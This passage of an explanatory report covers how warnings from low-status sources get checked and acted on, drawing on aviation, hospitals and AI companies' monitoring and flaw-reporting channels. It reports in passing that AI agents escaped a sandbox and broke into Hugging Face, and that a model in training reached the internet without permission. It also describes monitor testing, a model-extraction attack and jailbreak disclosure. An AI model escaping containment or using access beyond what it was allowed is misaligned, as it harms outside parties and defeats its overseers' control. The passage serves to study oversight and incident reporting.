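An internal warning can also concern a user. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's automated review system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for messages describing gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages were a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to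 tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

OpenAI said that it reported a user to the police only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that this account had not met that threshold. It contacted the police after the attack. According to the Journal, some of the dozen employees had called for an earlier report. Neither the others' arguments nor the rank of those who wanted to call the police is publicly known.

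The leaders showed little sign of disbelieving the monitor or the employees, since they accepted that the messages were bad enough for a ban. They seem to have disagreed with the employees about how likely real violence was, or how likely it had to be before the company told the police. A release schedule is unlikely to explain the decision, since no launch depended on it.

Requiring a threat to be imminent has a serious weakness. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even an accurate prediction of it in June 2025 could have failed the test. But a much lower threshold would also do harm. If one in 1,000 people who write such messages went on to attack someone (an illustrative figure), reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who would not attack anyone for every one who would. OpenAI argued that reporting people too readily could distress young users and their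 families and intrude on their privacy.

OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its revised criteria. No one knows whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, so a warning from OpenAI would have added to concerns they already had.

### Why most alerts from a good monitor are false

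As with a new employee, nobody yet knows how far to trust a newly installed monitor. Like the safety team in the password example, it can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because the events it looks for are rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month, and an agent does something seriously unauthorised in 10 of them. The monitor detects 90 per cent of these incidents and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless tasks.

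| Type of task | Number of tasks | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | About 1,009 |

The monitor is a very good source, with a likelihood ratio of 90 (0.9 / 0.01) compared with the safety team's 16, but only about one in 112 of its alerts is real.

Detecting more incidents would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real. If the monitor detected 99 per cent of incidents, about 1 per cent of its alerts would be real. If it instead cut its false alarms from 1 per cent of harmless tasks to 0.1 per cent, about 8 per cent would be real. A company that wants its staff to take alerts seriously should usually reduce false alarms first, as long as this doesn't make the monitor miss many more incidents.

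All of these alerts may be worth checking, even though more than 99 per cent are false. If a check costs $2,000 and could avoid a $1,000,000 loss, as assumed earlier, a report is worth checking when it has at least a 0.2 per cent chance of being right. Each alert has a chance of nearly 0.9 per cent. But if a check takes three hours, 1,009 alerts a month would take about 3,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 19 people. A company with four people checking alerts has to leave most of them unchecked or find a faster way to sort them.

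A second automated check can remove most of the false alerts. If it passes on 90 per cent of the real alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones, about 8 real alerts and 50 false ones remain, so one in seven is real. However, the company then misses about two incidents a month instead of one. The second check will remove fewer false alerts if both checks use AI models that misread the same harmless activity. OpenAI's expanded monitoring system, which Business Today described in October 2026, also passes suspicious activity through several automated layers before alerting a person.

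In August, OpenAI had also changed how it responds to alerts. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company now halts an activity immediately if its teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* puts the rule more mildly, saying teams "are expected to pause" the activity when a violation of a critical security boundary seems likely. Expecting a pause rather than requiring one leaves staff some room to carry on when a deadline is close.

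Either version of the rule shifts the burden of proof. On 27 June, the responders had traced the alert to something the agents were really doing, so they couldn't have confirmed that it was false. If the rule had existed and covered that alert, the evaluation should have stopped. But the rule would be hard to keep with about 1,000 false alerts a month. If staff failed to clear 5 per cent of them in time, they would halt 50 harmless tasks, and managers would soon want exceptions. With 50 false alerts a month, the same failure rate would halt two or three tasks.

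### Trusting alerts too much and too little

People can trust an automated system too much, even when they have better information in front of them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some volunteers in a simulated flying task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. These volunteers did worse on the monitoring part of the task than those without the aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

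Engineers who rely on a monitor may make the same mistake when it raises no alerts, especially about tasks it doesn't cover. At OpenAI, for example, the lack of alerts from an evaluation would have been no reason for a manager to feel reassured, because the evaluation wasn't monitored.

Mistakes can also make people trust a monitor too little. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson, Pomranky and colleagues (2003) found that participants at first considered an automated aid trustworthy, but distrusted even reliable aids after seeing them make errors. Learning why the aid might make mistakes led participants to trust it more and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted. A company that explains its monitor's false alarms to staff should therefore also tell them how often the monitor is right.

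People often ignore alarms that are usually false, in addition to responding more slowly, as the nurses did. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90 per cent of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. If a tenth of the alarms were real, they responded to about a tenth of all alarms. Someone who does this without being able to tell which alarms are real will miss about nine in ten real ones. With the monitor in the example, they would respond to one alert in 112 and miss almost every incident.

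Reviewers who look at every case can still overlook rare events. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. If people reviewing AI alerts also missed 30 per cent of the real incidents flagged to them, a monitor that detected 90 per cent of incidents would lead to action on only 63 per cent.

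False alarms may also do more damage than missed incidents. In *On the independence of compliance and reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that an aid prone to false alarms hurt people's overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made people less willing to respond to an alert and to rely on the aid when it was silent. These were laboratory tasks with short, repeated trials, so the size of the effect could be quite different for engineers who investigate an alert for hours.

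### How a monitor earns a record

A company can test a monitor much more thoroughly than a human reporter, because it can run the software on a year of old activity. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents broke into Hugging Face in the real incident.

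This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the system would detect the next incident. OpenAI expanded the system after the attack, when it already knew what the agents had done. A monitor that detects only half of all incidents would also have a 50 per cent chance of passing a single test. If a monitor detected 20 out of 20 varied incidents that its makers hadn't used to build it, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the monitor detects at least 86 per cent of incidents of that kind.

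Replaying an attack also doesn't show how often a monitor raises false alarms. A monitor that raised an alert every minute would have caught the agents even sooner. The company therefore needs to replay a large sample of ordinary activity too, and have people check some of it by hand for incidents that nobody noticed.

In September, a model in training reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. This was a great improvement on the response in June. But Frenkel and colleagues report that a retrospective review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had not detected at the time. A fair assessment of the monitor has to include any of these cases it should have caught, as well as the successes OpenAI announced.

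Seeded tests can provide evidence between real incidents. Staff plant harmless, staged violations among ordinary tasks and record which ones the monitor detects. If staff don't tell reviewers which alerts are staged, the test also measures how often reviewers dismiss alerts that deserve attention. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

Seeding can also make reviewers more attentive, because more of the alerts they see deserve a response. Suppose the company plants 20 violations a month among its 100,000 tasks and the monitor detects 18. The share of alerts that reviewers should catch rises from 9 in 1,009 (about 0.9 per cent) to 27 in 1,027 (about 2.6 per cent). Reviewers would still be looking for something rare, and they might learn to recognise the planted violations, which would make both them and the monitor look better than they are.

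A monitor's track record can go out of date, as curl's figures for AI-assisted reports did, even if the company doesn't change the monitor. A newly trained model may misbehave in ways the old one never did, or do harmless things that look like misbehaviour, so the company should repeat the seeded tests for each new model.

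## Which practices get a low-status warning checked and acted on?

Airlines and hospitals can't test a junior pilot or a patient's mother by replaying old activity, as a company can with a monitor. They have instead changed how people give and receive warnings. Some practices train the junior person to speak more plainly. Others require the senior person to answer, hand the decision to someone else, or make it less disruptive to act on a warning that may be wrong. Researchers have studied the training most, but they have mainly measured what people say and believe, not whether correct warnings led to action.

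### The fuel warnings on United 173

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people on board was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a loud thump and only the nose wheel's indicator light came on. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and the cabin staff prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The flight engineer warned him about the fuel, but the aircraft ran out and crashed in a suburb. Ten people died, including the flight engineer.

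According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the aircraft began circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute. Some 25 minutes before the crash, with about 5,000 pounds left, the captain asked for landing figures that assumed another 15 minutes in the air and 3,000 or 4,000 pounds remaining. The flight engineer replied that 15 minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". At that rate, they would have had about 1,700 pounds left after 15 minutes. The captain nevertheless had him tell the airline that they would land with about 4,000.

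The first officer also asked about the fuel several times. When the flight engineer later said that they had about 3,000 pounds "and that's it", the captain answered with instructions for what to do if the gear collapsed on touchdown. He didn't dispute the figure, and he soon gave it to air traffic control himself. But when the first officer later told him that they were about to lose an engine, he asked why. He seems to have believed the numbers without working out what they meant.

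The National Transportation Safety Board noted that a captain's stature can put subtle pressure on a crew to agree with him. This captain had flown about 27,600 hours and the first officer about 5,200. But the investigators could not tell whether the other two men had failed to get their concern across or hadn't fully grasped the danger. United's manual already required crew members to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice. Nobody told the captain when the engines would stop, or what he had to do before then, until it was too late.

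### Training the crew and the captain

The National Transportation Safety Board recommended assertiveness training for junior crew and training in "participative management" for captains. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm) reports that NASA held a workshop on such failures in 1979 and that United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. The training became known as crew resource management (CRM), and the law now requires it for pilots and cabin crew.

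Junior crew learn graded assertiveness, which means stating a concern more firmly each time it gets no adequate response. A common version has four steps. On United 173, the first officer could have asked how much fuel they had, then said he was worried about running out, then proposed turning for the runway at once, and finally told the captain to land immediately. He mostly stayed at the first step until an engine failed. Under the related two-challenge rule, someone who has raised a concern twice without a proper answer takes over or raises it with someone else.

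Captains learn to ask for other people's views, acknowledge a concern and say what they will do about it. They still make the final decision, but having to answer "we'll be short of fuel in 15 minutes" makes them think about the fuel, at least briefly.

Loyd and colleagues found that a softer style suits low-status experts, which suggests that the firmer steps could annoy the captain. This is one reason to train captains to expect these steps.

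Salas, Burke and colleagues, in *Team training in the skies*, reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management (CRM) training and found that trainees generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour. Helmreich and colleagues put most trust in audits in which observers watch crews on ordinary flights, with no consequences for the pilots. In these audits, crews also behaved better when their training included simulator practice and regular refreshers.

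Accident rates cannot show that CRM prevents crashes, because accidents are so rare and CRM programmes vary so much. Suppose an airline has a serious accident once every four years on average, and training halves that rate. Its chance of going four years without an accident rises from 37 to 61 per cent. Four years without an accident are therefore only slight evidence that the training works, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Whither CRM?*, cite two large reviews, covering aviation and other fields, that could not determine whether CRM made organisations safer. They also found few recent studies. They teach CRM themselves, so they have little reason to play down its benefits.

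The training also depends on the recipient's willingness to listen. Helmreich and colleagues report that every airline has a few pilots who reject CRM, that their colleagues know who they are, and that extra training has done little to change them. Among other pilots, too, support for the basic ideas slipped within a few years. A junior crew member who has learned to speak up may still be flying with a captain who rejects CRM.

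### Speaking-up training in hospitals

Hospitals have borrowed these methods, with mixed results. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes two similar experiments in which anaesthetists attended workshops on how to speak up and faced simulated situations that called for it. Pian-Smith and colleagues found that the anaesthetists spoke up better after the training, but Raemer and colleagues found no statistically significant change.

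The positive result is also less impressive than it sounds, because Pian-Smith and colleagues had told participants they would have opportunities to practise speaking up, and had expected much higher scores. Fear of superiors can't easily explain why participants in both experiments were less likely to speak up to a circulating nurse, who assists from outside the sterile area.

Other studies tend to measure whether people feel able to speak up, which is easier than actually challenging a surgeon. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a 2014 review, found two studies in which junior doctors' behaviour improved after training, and three in which more people felt able to speak up.

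Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training*, called the evidence on CRM in health care inconclusive because of weak study designs. The designs have not improved much since, at least in emergency care. Most of the studies in *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments*, a 2026 review, compared staff before and after training without a control group. Staff in such studies may give better answers after training because they have learned what the trainers want to hear.

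Even successful training in speaking up has limited effect if the people who hear the concerns don't act on them. Suppose juniors voice half of their accurate concerns and seniors act on 30 per cent of those they hear, so that 15 per cent of all accurate concerns lead to action. Training that gets juniors to voice 80 per cent would raise this to 24 per cent. Getting seniors to act on 60 per cent of what they hear, with no change in how often juniors speak up, would raise it to 30 per cent.

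### Martha's Rule

English hospitals have also tried letting people take a warning to someone else when the first recipient doesn't respond. The scheme, Martha's Rule, is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after her family's concerns about her worsening condition went unanswered. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents, Merope Mills and Paul Laity, then campaigned for the scheme.

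Martha's Rule has three parts, according to NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months*. Staff ask patients and families at least once a day, in a structured way, how the patient is doing. Staff who think a colleague isn't taking appropriate action can ask a different team for a review. Patients and families can also request an urgent review by calling a number that hospitals advertise on ward posters, so they don't have to persuade a doctor who has already dismissed their concern.

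NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the latest full figures, which cover September 2024 to March 2026. Hospitals received 13,481 calls, of which 4,336 (32 per cent) concerned acute deterioration, meaning a patient was rapidly getting worse. After 574 of those calls, the hospital transferred the patient to a higher or more specialised level of care. Another 1,930 led to other changes in treatment. Together, these made up nearly one in five of all calls. The 574 transfers include moves to specialist wards and specialist hospitals as well as to intensive care, so fewer patients probably went to intensive care.

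Many of the remaining calls were also about real problems. Luck reports in *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule* that in the first 18 months, almost 3,000 calls led hospitals to address other clinical issues, such as delays to medication, and 3,054 helped resolve problems with communication or discharge planning. These calls resemble the bug reports to curl that wrongly claimed a vulnerability but still identified something that needed fixing.

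NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* counts 1,781 calls from staff, 61 per cent of which helped to identify acute deterioration. Subtracting these from the totals for the same period leaves 10,520 calls from patients and families, of which 28 per cent did so. But patients and families called so much more often that they made 2,967 of the 4,047 calls that helped to identify deterioration. A staff-only helpline would have had about twice the confirmation rate but missed nearly three-quarters of these cases.

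Martha's parents see the calls from staff as clear evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to challenge affect care every day. That is plausible because these callers had clinical training and could already talk to the ward's doctors. Some may also have called because the responsible doctor was busy with another patient.

These figures don't measure how many lives the scheme has saved, because nobody knows what would have happened without the calls. Ward staff might have noticed many of the same patients getting worse an hour later. If staff would have transferred 80 per cent of the 574 in time anyway (an illustrative figure), about 115 were transferred in time because of the calls. The figures also don't measure how often a review team wrongly reassured a family. Hospitals joined the scheme at different times, so researchers could compare deaths and emergency transfers at early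 and late joiners over the same months. The National Institute for Health and Care Research will fund an evaluation that covers outcomes.

The interim evaluation of Martha's Rule looked at three hospital sites, where patients, families and staff felt that the scheme helped them be heard. It also found barriers for people who may need the scheme most, such as those who are isolated, have a cognitive impairment or speak little English. In a survey for the evaluation, 32 per cent of the public had heard of Martha's Rule, and people with a higher education were four times as likely to know about it. So although the scheme is open to everyone, it may mostly help people who are used to being heard.

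The helplines don't seem to have overloaded hospitals. The highest monthly total so far was 1,678 calls, in July 2026, according to LBC's *Martha’s Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England*. That is about one call every four days at each of the scheme's 221 sites. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts produced 69 calls and needed no extra clinical staff, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026). The health service plans to extend the scheme to all emergency departments by March 2028.

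### Stopping first and explaining later

Martha's Rule gives a worried person a second opinion, but someone else decides what to do. Workers on Toyota's assembly lines can start the response themselves. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord to summon a team leader, without first having to prove that the defect is serious. If the two can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, usually in about a minute, the line stops.

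The speed of the response matters as much as the worker's authority to pull the cord. If the worker had to spend 20 minutes convincing a manager, another 20 cars might leave the workstation with the same defect. The team leader usually fixes the problem before the line stops, so an unnecessary pull causes little disruption.

The effect of the cord is hard to isolate. In 1984, Toyota and General Motors reopened a General Motors factory in Fremont, California, and rehired much of its old workforce. Quality improved greatly, but the factory had adopted Toyota's training and management along with the cords.

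Many oil and construction companies have a similar rule, usually called stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. The rule only helps if someone recognises the danger. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this authority in April 2010, but the crew explained away the worrying results of a pressure test and carried on. The well blew out hours later, killing 11 people.

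### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hillside in Virginia after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly on the approach to Dulles airport. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots had reason to be wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA began to receive the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can write to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read each report and can telephone the reporter with questions before they remove the name and other identifying details. They alert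 the FAA and the industry to hazards and publish a database of reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

An airline that reads one of these alerts can't use the reporter's rank as a reason to discount the warning. The analysts can also notice when people at different airlines independently report the same hazard, the step that was missing before the TWA crash.

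The system has received well over a million reports. That is good evidence that people will use a confidential channel, but not that it has prevented accidents. Helmreich and colleagues point out that because reporting is voluntary, nobody can know how often incidents occur. NASA can't order an airline to fix anything, so the system does more to get warnings reported and believed than to get them acted on.

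### Repeating a colleague's point

A colleague can also raise a low-status speaker's standing by repeating their point and crediting them, which researchers call amplification. Roddel (2021), in *Peers who boost marginalized voices help others, and themselves, study shows*, describes two experiments in which people read or listened to an invented sales meeting. In the first, 1,188 people rated both the original speaker and the colleague as having higher status when the colleague amplified the idea than when the colleague stayed quiet or offered another idea. In the second, with 1,501 people, the benefits were the same whether the speakers were high-status men or low-status women. People also rated ideas as better when they were amplified.

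The researchers then tried the method at a non-profit organisation with 77 employees. Its director picked 22 people who she thought had too little influence, and the researchers trained them to amplify one another. Two weeks later, the trained employees' status had risen and the other employees' status had not changed. But people chosen because they have unusually little influence may gain some without any training, and two weeks is a short time.

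These studies concerned ideas and status, so they can't show that amplification gets a warning checked. The higher ratings for identical ideas are also a reason for caution, because a colleague who merely repeats a warning is not an independent source. A colleague who has reproduced the problem can avoid this by saying "Priya found this, and I saw it in two runs out of ten", which credits Priya and adds new evidence.

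### Which practices would suit an AI developer

The practices act on different obstacles, and each relies on conditions that an AI developer may not have.

| Practice | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Graded assertiveness | The reporter's words | A chance to try again |
| Captain's response | The recipient's duty | Someone who notices when no answer comes |
| Martha's Rule | Who decides | A quick check by a separate team |
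| Stop-work authority | Who decides first, and the cost of being wrong | Short, cheap stops |
| Confidential reporting | The reporter's risk | A trusted outside body |
| Amplification | Who vouches for the warning | A colleague willing to speak |

A version of Martha's Rule looks most promising for flaws that an engineer can reproduce. The hospital's review team can examine the patient, and doctors broadly agree on the danger signs. An engineer from a separate team can similarly run a reporter's prompt twenty times, or check a suspected data leak against the company's records. But there is no equally quick test for a chatbot that slowly talks someone into a bad decision, and two careful reviewers might disagree about whether it has a flaw.

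Far more people could ask an AI company for a second review than could ask a hospital ward, so the company would have to limit these reviews. It could offer them only to reporters whose first report it had rejected. If it rejected 10,000 reports a month, 2 per cent of those reporters asked for a second review, and each review took three hours, the work would take 600 hours a month, or about four full-time staff. The reviewers shouldn't answer to the manager who rejected the report or to the one responsible for the launch date. The company would still need to check low-ranked reports at random, because many people with a correct report won't ask for a second review.

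Stop-work authority suits internal tests well, since engineers can often pause a run and resume it later. The OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May 2026 could have paused the evaluation under such a rule, and anyone who wanted to resume it would have had to explain why that was safe. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule already works somewhat like this for alerts. If 200 engineers each wrongly paused a test for two hours once a year, the company would lose 400 hours of testing, a small loss compared with one break-in at another company. But managers would have to tolerate those mistakes without reprimanding anyone. Shutting down a product that millions of people rely on is much more disruptive, so for such products it may be wiser to let staff delay a launch by a day than to let anyone switch the product off.

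A duty to respond is cheaper than either of these, and an AI company could adopt it almost immediately. Triage staff would have to tell each reporter what they had decided and why. Under a written version of the two-challenge rule, if a reporter's second message didn't get a proper answer, it would automatically go to another team. The researcher requilence might then have had an answer from OpenAI before he went public about the suspected leak.

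Confidential reporting would be harder to copy. The FAA can offer pilots protection because it is the body that would otherwise punish them, whereas an AI company's staff mostly fear their employer. Developers would also have to trust an outside body with details of their systems. They would benefit from confidential reporting as airlines do, because they share weaknesses, such as the contractor that Meta and Anthropic both used.

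Graded assertiveness and amplification work best among colleagues who talk regularly. A bookkeeper who fills in a form once has no chance to press her concern more firmly and no colleague there to support her. The engineer who reproduces her problem can support her when escalating it, by writing that a customer found the flaw and that the engineer has confirmed it.

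## What channels and legal duties now exist for AI incident reports?

A duty to respond helps only people who can find somewhere to send a report, and many AI companies provide no public channel. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 96 companies (36 per cent) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Another 40 per cent paid rewards for valid reports, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and the other 8 per cent gave little more than an email address. Among companies that make the underlying models, only 8 per cent had no channel.

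A company with a channel for security bugs may still reject reports of safety problems. Only 48 of 264 companies mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies, and their willingness to accept reports of these flaws depended heavily on the type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (text that tricks a system into obeying an attacker) | 10 | 4 |
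| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving 47 of the companies. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies focused on technical attacks. A pharmacist who writes about a dangerous dose in an AI's answer is reporting harmful output or a hallucination, so many of these policies would exclude her report regardless of her status.

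Some companies excluded flaws with too little demonstrable impact, and others excluded flaws because the behaviour was expected. Five objected that nobody could reproduce the behaviour consistently, which is a poor reason when a system's answers vary from one run to the next.

These figures cover what companies published, not how they treated the reports they received. They also end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its separate programme for safety risks.

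### One form for many recipients

A reporter may need to use several channels, because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. The paper's alternative is FLARE-AI, an open-source form released in July 2026 that produces one report the reporter can send to many recipients.

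Reporting forms differ greatly in length. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve systems, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. OpenAI's security form required answers to 4 questions, while the one run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) required 18 to 20. Only three of the twelve systems allow anonymity.

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security researchers and groups that keep databases of incidents. Those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on them. Developers, for instance, asked for the reporter's country and a way to identify the exact session in which the problem occurred. Those who send reports wanted a short form, and security researchers warned that too many required fields would put people off.

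Long and short report forms both have drawbacks. Suppose each required field makes 3 per cent of the remaining reporters give up. A form with 6 required fields then loses 17 per cent of reporters, and one with 20 loses 46 per cent. The people who give up probably know the least about model versions, but they may still have seen the worst harm. However, a triage team that receives only a sentence or two can't check much, so it is more likely to judge the report by the sender's reputation.

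The FLARE-AI form requires 6 fields and offers up to 30. Reporters first say whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and their answers determine which other questions appear. A reporter who doesn't know which model they used can say so. Reporters also say separately how serious a flaw is for one person and for society, because academics pointed out that a problem such as sycophancy can look minor in one conversation but become severe across millions.

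Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports or speeds up triage. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, which helped remove confusing questions but can't show how recipients would respond. At its launch, the system was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

### What a recipient can check without knowing the sender

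Longpre and colleagues give an example of a completed report, which appears to describe an attack that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2024. The reporter claims to have extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through OpenAI's API. The sender gives an email address and a note that they are an independent observer, but no employer, job title or track record.

A recipient could still check the claim. A language model turns its input text into a list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. There are tens of thousands of scores, but if the list has 1,024 numbers, every set of scores is a combination of the same 1,024 patterns. An outsider who collects enough sets of scores can count the patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical method, to find the list's length.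 The reporter gives this length as 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

OpenAI knows the true lengths, so an employee could compare them with the report in minutes. A bluffer might guess them too, because they are common sizes. If a bluffer picked each one at random from five common sizes, they would get both right one time in 25. A match would have a likelihood ratio of about 25, enough to raise a 3 per cent probability that the report is genuine to 44 per cent. The reporter also claims to have recovered the numbers in the layer itself with very little error. Nobody could guess millions of those, so a match there would confirm the report.

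Other fields describe the method. They state that the attacker needs only ordinary access, name the two settings the attack relies on and mention that code is available. An engineer can confirm that the interface offers those settings and then run the code. Another field gives the reporter's plan to publish within 30 days, which affects the report's urgency but not its credibility. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities, yet only two of the existing forms ask for it.

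Some fields still depend on the reporter's judgement. The example rates the flaw's severity as high and classes it as an incident that has already caused harm, although the reporter found it through testing. It also names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, while the description is about ada and babbage. A triage team that didn't know the reporter could take these inconsistencies as carelessness and reject a correct finding. The team should instead ask which model the reporter meant and run the code on it.

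Few users could write such a report, but an optional field for the session identifier may help them more than any other field. The bookkeeper whose folder disappeared can't say how to reproduce the deletion. If she supplies the identifier and the company still has the logs, an engineer can read what she told the agent and what it did, so her standing would hardly matter.

FLARE-AI's final design makes contact details optional. Its privacy protections include replacing the reporter's identity with a code that recipients can't easily turn back into a name. If each person always had the same code, a company could work out how often a reporter's past reports had been confirmed without knowing who the reporter was, which would remove one of the main drawbacks of anonymous reports.

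### Safe harbour and a coordination centre

FLARE-AI grew out of a 2025 paper with 34 authors. In their summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel propose standard reports and a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its testing rules. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, but in only 18 per cent of those that didn't.

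A safe harbour protects researchers but does not oblige the company to believe them. It could still make their reports more convincing, because researchers who fear a lawsuit may leave out how they found a flaw, and engineers often need to know the method to check it. A company can promise not to sue only on its own behalf, so a researcher whose test also reaches another firm's software, as Hacktron's did, may need a second promise from that firm.

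Longpre and Appel also want developers to pay for reports of safety flaws, not just security flaws. Their most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, from suppliers of training data to makers of apps. The center would also decide how long to wait before telling the public. The software industry already has a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled vulnerability reports since 1988.

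### The case of jailbreaks

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers have no good way to report jailbreaks. They are most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But researchers must first be admitted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades their findings against criteria they can't see.

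Other developers mostly exclude jailbreaks. This is compatible with Piao and colleagues listing Google and Meta among the nine companies most supportive of AI reports, because a company can welcome AI reports in general and still exclude this type. One of Google's reasons is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Its effect on the software is limited to that session, but the user could build a weapon with the answer and harm other people.

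In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address xAI gave for such problems. He included screenshots and redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. xAI may have read the email and fixed the problem without telling him, so the lack of a personal reply doesn't prove that anyone doubted him.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest another reason for silence. A company that records a known danger creates evidence that people could later use to sue it for negligence, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody acknowledge the report. A better reputation wouldn't help a reporter much in that case.

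Gleave's experience supports that. He is well established in the field and runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for several leading developers. The article reports that the companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. The two also found that they had to contact people they knew at the companies to get attention, as Wardle did with his report to OpenAI.

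One of Anthropic's programmes is more open. After a reported jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to its model Claude Fable 5, the company began accepting reports of cyber jailbreaks for that model from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers receive no payment, but they can tell other affected companies and may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic's programme for weapons-related reports remains closed.

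One proposal is that all developers should keep reporting channels open all year, narrow their non-disclosure agreements and share jailbreaks with one another. Each developer would also publish its criteria for a serious jailbreak and let reporters appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its published statistics would include that decision. The published criteria address unwarranted discounting most directly, because an unknown researcher could use them to show that a finding qualifies as serious.

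In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, notify every affected company and coordinate publication. Both authors work in the field that would benefit, so their view of the companies' motives warrants some caution, but their complaints about closed programmes and hidden criteria rest partly on the programmes' own rules.

### Volume, abuse and dangerous detail

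Easier reporting could overwhelm the recipients, as happened to curl's maintainers. A form that sends each report to many recipients makes this worse. If 1,000 reports each go to twelve developers and each check takes three hours, the developers will spend a total of 36,000 hours. A clearinghouse could check every report once in 3,000 hours. If 100 reports were correct and it passed on only those, the developers would need another 3,600 hours, for a total of 6,600.

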